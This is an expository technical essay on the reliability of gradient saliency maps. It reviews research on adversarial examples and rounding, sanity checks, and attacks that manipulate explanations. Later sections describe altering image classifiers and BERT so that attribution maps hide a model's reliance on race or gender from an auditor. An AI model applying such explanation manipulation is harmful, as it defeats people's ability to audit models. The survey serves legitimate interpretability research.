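Small changes do add up when they affect the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by one level is invisible, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of √150,528/255, or about 1.52. That is almost as far as turning one white pixel black, a visible change that moves the image about 1.73.

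### A ripple that no image file can reveal

Suppose we add the following term to a model's output, where x is one pixel value:

0.01 × sin(255πx)

At grey level k, x is k/255 and the sine is sin(πk), which is zero for every whole number k. The extra term therefore doesn't change the output for any image that a file can store. Its derivative is 0.01 × 255π × cos(πk), which is about 8 at even levels and −8 at odd ones.

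| Grey level | Added output | Added derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8.01 |
| 100.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | −8.01 |

If the model's own derivative is 0.5, gradient saliency gives the pixel 8.5 at level 100 and −7.5 at level 101. The gradient at level 100 implies that raising the pixel by one level will increase the output by about 0.033, but the true increase is 0.002. If every pixel had such a ripple, a signed saliency map would mostly show which pixels have even grey levels.

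The ripple x − 0.001 × sin(510πx), discussed earlier, gave every valid pixel value the same wrong derivative. This one also makes the derivative jump between neighbouring levels, so it would produce both noise and instability among valid images. The steps between grey levels are too small to see, but a function's values at those levels still don't determine its gradient. Whether trained networks contain ripples like this is an empirical question.

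### Rounding adversarial examples

Some evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Most methods for finding them treat pixel values as continuous, so the attacker must round the result before saving it as an image. An attack that relied on odd behaviour between grey levels would stop working after rounding.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer, then rounded each pixel value to the nearest level, which they said would "slightly degrade" the result. When they needed to repair the damage, they searched for a fix by changing one pixel value at a time by whole levels, and this search never failed.

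Carlini and Wagner counted only attacks that worked on valid images, and succeeded on all 1,000 photographs they tried with Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The average distance to an image with some wrong label was 0.32, the same as changing about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 colour values by one level each. They also report that they could obtain any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. But the largest change to any value averaged about 1 level for the easiest wrong label and 2.5 for the least likely one, so some labels probably needed slightly more than a one-level change.

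Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, reached a more alarming conclusion. They ran 20 publicly available attack tools and measured how often each attack still worked after rounding. Rounding affected 14 of the tools, and eight lost more than half of their successes. These are the results for four attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
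|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 100% | 10% |

The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Bu and colleagues used the default settings, which did not include the repair step. When they added it in a test on handwritten digits, success after rounding rose from 22.89 to 99.67 per cent, and the changes to the images hardly grew. On ImageNet, they instead set Carlini and Wagner's attack to produce a more confident wrong answer. This raised its success after rounding from 10 to 99 per cent, but also increased the typical change to a colour value from about 0.3 to 0.6 of a level.

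Those sizes explain why the attack failed so often. The original image has whole-number values, so rounding cancels any change smaller than half a level. For example, suppose a linear model adds up 1,000 pixel values and changes its answer when the sum rises by 300 levels. Raising every pixel by 0.3 of a level changes the answer, but rounding reverses this. Raising 300 pixels by one level also changes the answer, and the change survives rounding. Because this can happen in a linear model, a large loss from rounding is not a sign of strange behaviour between levels. Bu and colleagues were right that the damage can be severe if it isn't repaired, but Carlini and Wagner were also right that it is easy to repair.

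BIM, the attack that lost no successes to rounding, changes pixel values by whole levels. Bu and colleagues also tried a version from a software package that, by default, shrinks each successful change as far as it can. With this step, rounding undid 90 per cent of BIM's successes. The network and the images were the same, so the losses came from how small the changes were.

BIM's success shows that the gradient at a valid image, which gradient saliency also uses, carries information about whole-level steps. At each step, BIM computes the gradient and moves every pixel value by whole levels in the direction of its derivative's sign. These steps fooled the network on every image. They would have had no consistent effect on the output if ripples between levels had determined the signs.

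An attack can succeed even when the gradient carries little information about any one pixel and would make a very noisy map. Suppose every colour value in an Inception v3 image had an effect of the same size, and the derivative had the right sign for only 51 per cent of them. The right signs would still outnumber the wrong ones by more than 5,000, and the combined effect of changing all the values could be large.

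Carlini and Wagner also measured the network's output between valid images, along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The score for the wrong class, before conversion to a probability, rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The score therefore has no large deviations from linearity on that line, but it could still have small, steep ones, because a ripple of height 0.01 would barely affect the correlation.

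### The same prediction with a different map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for image changes that alter the explanation but keep the predicted class, unlike adversarial examples, which change the prediction. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labelled correctly. They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with their own network, which was 73 per cent accurate.

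They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. For each method, they divided the absolute scores by their sum, so that only relative importance counted. They then compared the maps before and after a change to the image, mainly by the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that stayed in the top 1,000 and by the correlation between the two rankings of all pixels.

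No colour value could change by more than a set number of grey levels, up to a limit of 8, which is about 3 per cent of the range. Ghorbani and colleagues made three kinds of change:

- *Random noise* moved each value up or down by the full limit, with the direction chosen at random.
- *The top-k attack* searched for a change that reduced the scores of the 1,000 most important pixels.
- *The centre attack* searched for a change that moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible.

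After random noise of 8 grey levels, fewer than 30 per cent of the original top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average, for all three attribution methods. For comparison, two random selections of 1,000 pixels from an image of 50,000 would share about 2 per cent. The attacks changed the maps far more than random noise did, and even attacks limited to 2 levels changed them significantly. Integrated Gradients resisted both noise and attacks better than the plain gradient and DeepLIFT, but it was still fragile.

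*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) describes one of the attacked images, a monarch butterfly. The network still recognised the butterfly after the attack, but the highest scores had moved from the pattern on its wings to green leaves in the background.

Overlap among the top pixels is a strict measure. If 5,000 pixels in an important region have similar scores, a slight disturbance can replace most of the top 1,000 even though the map still highlights the same region. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed small areas, whereas the centre attack moved the whole map. Ordinary noise is therefore a reason to distrust the scores of single pixels, and someone who wants to mislead a user can also move the important region.

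The random changes were whole numbers of levels, so they turned one valid image into another, except where values went below 0 or above 255. The attacks moved in steps of half a level, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not mention rounding the results. Rounding would shift each value by at most half a level, compared with changes of up to 8, so it would probably not undo much. In the random-noise experiment, which needed no rounding, the plain gradient was unstable between images that a file can store.

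*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticizes attack-based tests because their results depend on how easily an adversary can fool the model. It instead compares explanations for inputs that the model treats as similar. Two photographs that look identical to a person may cause quite different activity inside a network, even if the predicted class is the same.

### Why the gradient turns

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the instability to curvature. If δ is a small change to the image x, the gradient changes by approximately

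∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives, which measure how each first derivative changes as each pixel changes. In a linear model, H is zero and the gradient is the same for every image, so a saliency map can be fragile only if the model is nonlinear.

An example with two pixels shows how a map can reverse while the output stays the same. Let a and b be the number of levels by which each pixel exceeds 100, and let the output be

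S(a, b) = √(a² + b²)

| a, b | Output | Gradient | Effect of one more level in a | Effect of one more level in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0, 3 | 3 | (0, 1) | 0.16 | 1 |

Changing each pixel by three levels moves all the importance from one pixel to the other. Both images are valid, and both gradients roughly match the effect of changing a pixel by a whole level. The model responds to different pixels in the two images, so the reply of Potyka and colleagues, that an unstable model should have an unstable explanation, would apply. With the sine ripple, the gradient also changes between valid images, but the effects of whole levels stay the same, so the instability is an artefact of the gaps between levels.

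Curvature matters more when an image has many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues show this with a single unit, S = g(w · x), where w holds the weights and g is a curved function. A change of size ε in every value, in the direction of its weight's sign, alters each derivative by a relative amount of about

ε × (Σᵢ |wᵢ|) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

The sum of the absolute weights grows with the number of inputs, even if the length of w stays fixed. Suppose all the weights have the same size, w has length 1, g is the logistic function and w · x is 2. Changing every value by one level reduces the derivatives by 16 per cent for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by 73 per cent for an image with 150,528 values. This agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb than ImageNet maps, although they also used different networks for the two data sets.

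A single unit can't reproduce the whole effect. Its derivatives all shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The change to the input that shrinks them also moves the output. But a network with several units can shift importance from one unit's weights to another's while its output stays nearly constant.

To test whether real networks have this freedom, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest. The two were generally close to perpendicular. Most pairs of random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also close to perpendicular, so the result needs no special explanation, but it shows that the map and the prediction are not coupled as they are in a single unit.

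### Choosing the new map in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explanation match a picture of their choice. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat. In another, they made the map display a sentence stating that the map had been manipulated.

Their method starts with an image x and a target map hᵗ, and uses gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that makes this sum small:

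‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them. The second derivative of a standard ReLU is zero almost everywhere, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, and then tested the altered image on the original ReLU network.

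The attack was tested on the VGG-16 network with 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, including the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The resulting explanations closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

They kept every pixel value between the minimum and the maximum, but do not mention rounding to whole grey levels. An attack that fits a detailed target may rely on fractions of a level, as Carlini and Wagner's did. Their result is therefore weaker evidence than Ghorbani and colleagues' random-noise result about how saliency changes from one valid image to another, but stronger evidence about how much the gradient can vary.

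Dombrowski and colleagues explain that freedom geometrically. All the images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way. They prove that, for a softplus network, the change in the gradient's direction between two images on the surface is at most

(largest curvature) × (distance along the surface)

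In the example with two pixels, the surface is a circle with a radius of 3 levels. Its curvature is 1/3 and a quarter of its circumference is 4.71 levels, so the limit is 4.71 × 1/3 = 1.57. The actual change, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), has length 1.41. Two nearly identical images can be far apart along the surface, which is the distance that matters for their explanations.

The theorem also suggests a remedy. Softplus has the formula

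(1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

and the largest possible curvature is proportional to β. With β = 1, a unit's slope rises gradually, from 0.27 at an input of −1 to 0.73 at an input of 1, instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the trained weights and the predictions, but used softplus units with β around 1 to compute the explanation. This brought back the original map for images they had already manipulated. Smoothed explanations were also substantially harder to manipulate when they attacked them directly.

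SmoothGrad gave similar protection. For a network with a single layer, averaging the gradient over a certain bell-shaped distribution of noise is provably the same as replacing ReLU with softplus. For deeper networks, the two kinds of map only look alike. The softplus version needs one forward and backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Both maps describe functions smoother than the model itself.

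*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) repeated both kinds of attack on other networks, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. Explanations averaged over random noise were more robust than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on most measures, especially for ImageNet. Other researchers have used adversarial training as a defence, but *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) points out that these defences improved test results without guaranteeing that the map would stay the same under every permitted change.

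### Could hidden ripples still be the cause?

Curvature and gaps in the data can occur together. The sine ripple, for example, is extremely curved between grey levels, with a second derivative of up to about 6,400. Whether discreteness matters depends on the distance over which the network bends. If it bends over several levels, as in the square-root example, the bend is visible on valid images and discreteness is irrelevant. The network can bend back and forth within one level only because no valid images lie between grey levels.

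The sine ripple could not have produced Ghorbani and colleagues' result for random noise. Moving a pixel by 8 levels keeps even levels even and odd levels odd, so the ripple's derivative would not change. A less regular ripple could have produced the result, but random noise also replaced more than 70 per cent of the top pixels for Integrated Gradients, and ripples that each depend on one pixel alone can't explain that if the integral is exact. The integral of such a ripple along the path equals its height at the image minus its height at the baseline. The height is zero at any valid image, so the integral depends only on the baseline, and noise in the image doesn't change it.

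This argument has two weak points. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and a change of 8 grey levels can alter a small difference considerably. A ripple that involves several pixels at once could also survive the integration, as the extra term did in the two-word example.

The amount of noise that SmoothGrad needs is further evidence for broader bends. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level would remove over 99 per cent of the sine ripple's average effect on the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues preferred 10 to 20 per cent of the range, which is 25 to 51 levels. If most of the visible noise in saliency maps came from ripples within single levels, far less added noise would have been enough. But they chose these amounts by eye, and strong smoothing may make a map look better for other reasons.

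A direct test would compare each derivative with the actual effect of raising that colour value by one level, in both the original and the altered image. If the two agree in both images, the network's response to real pixel changes has shifted and the gradient measures it correctly. If the derivatives change but the effects stay the same, the gaps between levels are the cause. Neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Dombrowski and colleagues report this comparison, although checking all three colours of the top 1,000 pixels would take only 3,000 extra runs of the network per image. Without this comparison, the case for curvature over several levels is strong but indirect.

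## Shifted inputs and randomised weights: what two well-known tests found

Critics of saliency maps often cite two other studies. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) changed the numbers that encode an image without changing what the network computes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. The plain gradient passed both tests. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) lists both studies among those that cast doubt on saliency methods, but does not mention this result.

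### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans and colleagues propose a requirement called *input invariance*: if a change to the data makes no difference to the model, it should make no difference to the explanation. To test this, they add a constant m to every input and adjust the bias (the constant term) of each neuron in the first layer to cancel it. A neuron that computed w·x + b gets the new bias b − w·m, so that

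w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, and its output stays the same.

Changing a temperature from Celsius to kelvin is a shift of this kind, because it adds 273.15 to every reading. Suppose a model computes 2x + 5 from a temperature in Celsius. The equivalent model for kelvin is 2x − 541.3. At 20 °C they give:

| | Celsius | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|
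| Input | 20 | 293.15 |
| Output | 45 | 45 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 40 | 586.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 40 | 586.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline at water's freezing point | 40 | 40 |

One more degree raises the output by 2 on either scale, so the gradient stays the same. Gradient times input changes because it depends on which temperature is labelled zero. Integrated Gradients also changes if the baseline is always the number zero, but not if it is always the same physical temperature. Temperature is continuous, so these failures do not require discrete inputs.

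Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One network read black as 0 and white as 1, and the other read black as −1 and white as 0. Both classified 98.3 per cent of digits correctly. Besides the methods in the temperature example, they tested:

- Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the signal passes back through a ReLU unit.
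- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions.
- PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate from the data what patterns drive each neuron.

The plain gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet and PatternAttribution gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. SmoothGrad gave identical maps when it averaged plain gradients, but not when it averaged gradient times input.

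Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, because black shifted from 0 to −1 with the rest of the data. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to the images instead of the same number to every pixel, because they kept a uniform baseline. Also adding the pattern to the baseline would have fixed this, since the score depends only on the difference between the input and the baseline.

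They also made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Under gradient times input, a pixel with value 0.5 and gradient 2 has a score of 1. If the cat drawing requires a score of 1.4, the pixel's value must rise to 0.7, a shift of 0.2. They limited each shift to 0.3 to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline, but not from PatternAttribution. It can't appear in a map of the plain gradient, because the shift leaves the gradient unchanged.

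Normalising the data before computing the explanation can undo such a shift, though Kindermans and colleagues warn that this won't work for every transformation. The plain gradient isn't affected by a shift, but it does depend on the input's units. If the temperature is given in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the gradient falls from 2 to about 1.11, because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller. Integrated Gradients, with the freezing point as its baseline, still gives 40.

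### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. An edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a network, can produce a map that looks like a convincing explanation.

In their *weight test*, they replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, then worked down layer by layer until the whole network was random. They also tried randomising one layer at a time. In their *label test*, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of them. The network could do this only by memorising, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a map barely changes in these tests, it can't explain what the original network learned.

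The weight test used Inception v3 on ImageNet, and both tests used smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The similarity of maps was measured by rank correlation, by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and by comparing their edges. As a check, gradient maps were also compared with random noise, and all three measures were within 0.002 of zero.

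They calculated the rank correlation for both the signed scores and their absolute values. This choice can reverse the result. For example, the scores (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a rank correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without them.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop failed the weight test because its maps showed no change however much of the network was random. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, Guided Backprop's maps were virtually indistinguishable before and after complete randomisation. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps, also failed.

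Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Even after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the saliency maps. The maps' correlation with the originals also remained high when computed on absolute values, but it fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. Both methods multiply by the input, so their maps keep some of the image's structure. In an MNIST digit, for example, the black background always scores zero, which preserves the digit's outline.

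Adebayo and colleagues described their study as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### The dispute over Integrated Gradients

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had made the broader claim that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black and score zero in both the trained and the random network's maps. These shared zeros raise the correlation between the maps' absolute values. Setting the same half of the entries to zero in two vectors of random positive numbers raised their correlation above 0.8.

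When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation after randomisation was about 0.4. Multiplying the image by two unrelated random vectors gave almost the same correlation, 0.424. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addressed these concerns and reported results both with and without signs. The two sides still agreed that a map without signs could mislead a viewer, and Sundararajan and Taly called for more work on how to display the scores.

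### Noise can pass the test

Adebayo and colleagues point out that a linear model with random weights has a gradient map of white noise, so the gradient passes the weight-randomisation test, as it should. But a method that ignored the network and generated new random scores each time would also pass, which is why Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this affects the ranking of real methods. One factor in the SSIM formula is

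(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 1 for identical patches and about 0.005 for uncorrelated ones. A noisy method gets a near-perfect score whether or not the noise has anything to do with the network. Gradients of ReLU networks often resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's success in the test may come from the very property that critics complain about.

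In an occlusion test on ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is the reverse of their order in the weight randomisation test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect too, because it creates somewhat implausible images.

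Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either. Residual connections can also carry signals past a randomised layer. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how quickly their maps change, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backprop maps survived the randomisation of every layer. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a check of whether randomisation affects an explanation at all.

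Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage of noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The gradient's maps then stayed much more similar after randomisation, which showed that noise had helped the gradient, while Guided Backprop's scores barely moved. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

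Their other version of the test measures how much the entropy (complexity) of a map's scores rises when the whole network is randomised. Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient on this version. This version may be biased in the opposite direction, because a map that is already noisy can't become much noisier. A rise in entropy from 2 to 3 counts as 50 per cent, but a rise from 3.8 to 4 counts as only about 5 per cent. Hedström and colleagues found that no method consistently did best. They concluded that every method they tried, including Guided Backprop, passes the yes-or-no check.

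### The choice of images also matters

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers another reason why a map might change little when the network's weights are randomised. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, and the two maps will then look alike even if the method is sound.

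They therefore made images in which only one of two objects mattered. In one task, a network was given pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the object from a particular group of categories. Maps for a random network highlighted both photographs. After training, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted only the one that determined the answer. These are example maps rather than a score over many images, but they show that the plain gradient can highlight the right object in ordinary digital images.

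A small change to a method can also be enough for it to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients for all possible labels instead of only the predicted one, and with this change gradient times input and LRP both passed.

Researchers still use the weight test, but with lower expectations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a general statistical test for interpretability methods, but calls removing the false findings it catches "a low bar".

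### Would discreteness show up in either test?

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the weight test on both images and text in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. For images, they compared Integrated Gradients with a version that leaves out the multiplication by the input, and found that the SSIM after randomisation was almost half as high without it. For film reviews classified by BERT, the similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplication. They suggest that embeddings lack the strong visual structure of images, and that positive and negative scores cancel out when summed into one score per word.

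Explanations of text passed more easily than explanations of images, even though the gaps between valid inputs are much larger for words than for pixels. But noise also passes easily, and the study measured similarity differently for text and images, so the result doesn't show that gradients are better on text.

A gradient could pass both tests even if gaps between valid inputs had made it useless. The earlier ripple, 0.01 × sin(255πx), distorts the gradient without affecting any valid image. If we shift the pixel values and adjust the network to match, the ripple shifts too and the misleading map stays the same, so the gradient passes the test of Kindermans and colleagues. If the ripple comes from the learned weights, randomising them changes the map, so the gradient also passes the weight test. Passing both tests is therefore not evidence against the claim that discrete inputs make gradients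 unreliable. The failures of other methods don't support that claim either, because they come from multiplying by the input or from altering the backward pass.

Discreteness does matter to one remark by Kindermans and colleagues. They say that networks with different weights can have different gradients even if they make identical predictions for every input. The gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so this can happen only if the networks agree on valid images but differ at points between grey levels. Someone could therefore alter a network so that its explanations mislead while its predictions on valid images stay the same.

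## Models with the same outputs and different gradients

Potyka and colleagues also blame discrete data for the results of Heo and Wang, who altered the model rather than the data. Gaps between valid inputs do make such alterations possible, but so do other conditions that continuous data can meet.

### Image classifiers with redirected maps

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer hides this bias by training the model further until its explanations highlight other features, while its accuracy stays about the same. An auditor who sees only the altered model can't tell that it was changed.

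Heo and colleagues ran their main experiments on three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They trained each one further to produce misleading maps, such as maps that always highlight the edge of the image or avoid the pixels that originally scored highest. The original networks classified 72.4, 76.1 and 74.4 per cent of the validation images correctly, and the altered ones lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. In another version, they trained the networks to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "firetruck". When they aimed this swap at LRP, it succeeded on about 95 per cent of 200 test images for VGG19 but on none for DenseNet121.

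Ghorbani and colleagues had to attack each image separately, but here a single altered network gave misleading maps for images throughout the validation set, which was not used in the further training. The table shows how often the maps for 10,000 validation images moved to the edge of the image.

| Method the alteration targeted | Maps measured | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
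| LRP | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| LRP | Plain gradient | 66.8% | 81.1% | 88.2% |
| GradCAM | GradCAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| GradCAM | Plain gradient | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.1% |

This is weaker evidence against gradient saliency than the study's reputation suggests. Heo and colleagues did not target the plain gradient in these tests, because its maps were too noisy. They measured only whether altering a model to mislead another method also misled the plain gradient, which they took at a late layer instead of at the pixels. For the kinds of misleading map other than the swap, the plain gradient's figure ranged from 0.1 to 66.7 per cent.

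They also checked whether an altered network had changed which parts of the image it relied on, since its new map would then be correct. They took a DenseNet121 whose GradCAM maps they had redirected, deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how far the predictions fell. Deleting pixels in the original map's order lowered both networks' predictions by almost the same amount. Deleting them in the new map's order lowered predictions less than deleting pixels at random. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new map was wrong.

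Heo and colleagues' explanation is that many different decision boundaries can separate the same images about equally well, and the gradients near them can point in very different directions. However, models with equal accuracy can still make different predictions. When ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.0 per cent, the two versions must have disagreed on at least 3.1 per cent of the images, and possibly on many more.

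### Text models that seem to read the wrong words

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, kept the predictions much closer to the original model's. They combined BERT with a small second network that gives almost equal scores to every possible answer but has large gradients at words they chose. Adding its scores to BERT's hardly changes the prediction, but its gradients dominate those of the combined model.

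The tests covered four tasks: judging film reviews (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), answering questions (SQuAD), and telling from a biography whether someone is a surgeon or a physician. In one version, the second network had large gradients at the first word, and accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points on any task. Across the two versions, the combined model's predictions matched BERT's 99 per cent of the time on reviews and 98 per cent on SNLI.

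The table shows how often the first word received the highest score, before and after the alteration. "Gradient" here means the absolute value of gradient times input.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| SNLI | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| SQuAD | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
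| Biographies | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

In the biographies, such an alteration could hide the model's reliance on gender. Wang and colleagues had encouraged this reliance by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data. In the original model, the gradient scored pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15 per cent above the average word. After the researchers moved the large gradients to common words such as "the", the pronouns scored 56 per cent below average. Integrated Gradients still scored them well above average.

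Integrated Gradients probably held up because of completeness. The second network contributes little to the change in output if it scores all answers almost equally at both ends of the path. This protection was only partial. When the researchers also trained BERT to have small gradients of its own, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8 per cent of film reviews, but in only 5.6 per cent of SNLI texts. Methods that use only the model's outputs, such as LIME, are unaffected by misleading gradients, but they can be manipulated in other ways.

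### One function added to every score

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because exp(g(x)) cancels from the top and bottom of the softmax fraction. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

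Take a classifier with two features, a and b, whose score for "cat" is 2a and whose score for "dog" is 0. Now add 10b to both scores. At a = 1 the results are:

| | Original | After adding 10b |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the "cat" score | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Gradient of the "cat" probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

The score's gradient now ranks b far above a, even though b has no effect on the classification. This happens at every point, whether or not it is in the data, so discrete inputs are not the cause of the misranking.

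The problem disappears if we differentiate the probability, as Baehrens and colleagues did, instead of the score. Differentiating the difference between two class scores also works, because g cancels. Many saliency methods differentiate a single class score, which Srinivas and Fleuret recommend against. Their result can't explain the text models' behavior, since Wang and colleagues differentiated the loss, which depends only on the probabilities. The second network's scores must therefore have differed slightly between answers, and those small differences must have changed steeply enough with the input for their gradient to dominate BERT's.

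If training leaves g free, it is puzzling that the gradients of ordinary classifiers show any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also contain an unintended model of the images. The exponential of a class score can be read as a measure of how typical an image is of that class. Adding g changes this measure for every image without changing which class fits best. On this reading, the gradient of the score points towards more typical images, and it should look sensible if the measure is roughly accurate.

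They tested this by training an 18-layer ResNet in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 78.0 per cent. The other three methods improved the unintended image model (72.2 per cent), made it worse (74.9 per cent) or only penalised large gradients (76.6 per cent). They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy fell. The networks with the improved image model and with the gradient penalty lost the least accuracy, and the one with the worsened image model lost the most.

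The gradients of the two best networks identified pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradient did. Replacing a pixel is a large change, and a smoother network's gradient may predict the effect of such a change better. All four networks trained on the same images, so gaps between pixel values alone can't explain the differences between them.

### When agreement fixes the gradient

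Suppose two differentiable functions have the same output at an input x and at every point within some small distance of it. The derivative with respect to feature i is the limit, as h shrinks, of

(f(x + heᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Once h is smaller than that distance, this ratio is the same for both functions, and so is its limit. The functions therefore have identical gradients at x, even if their internal calculations differ.

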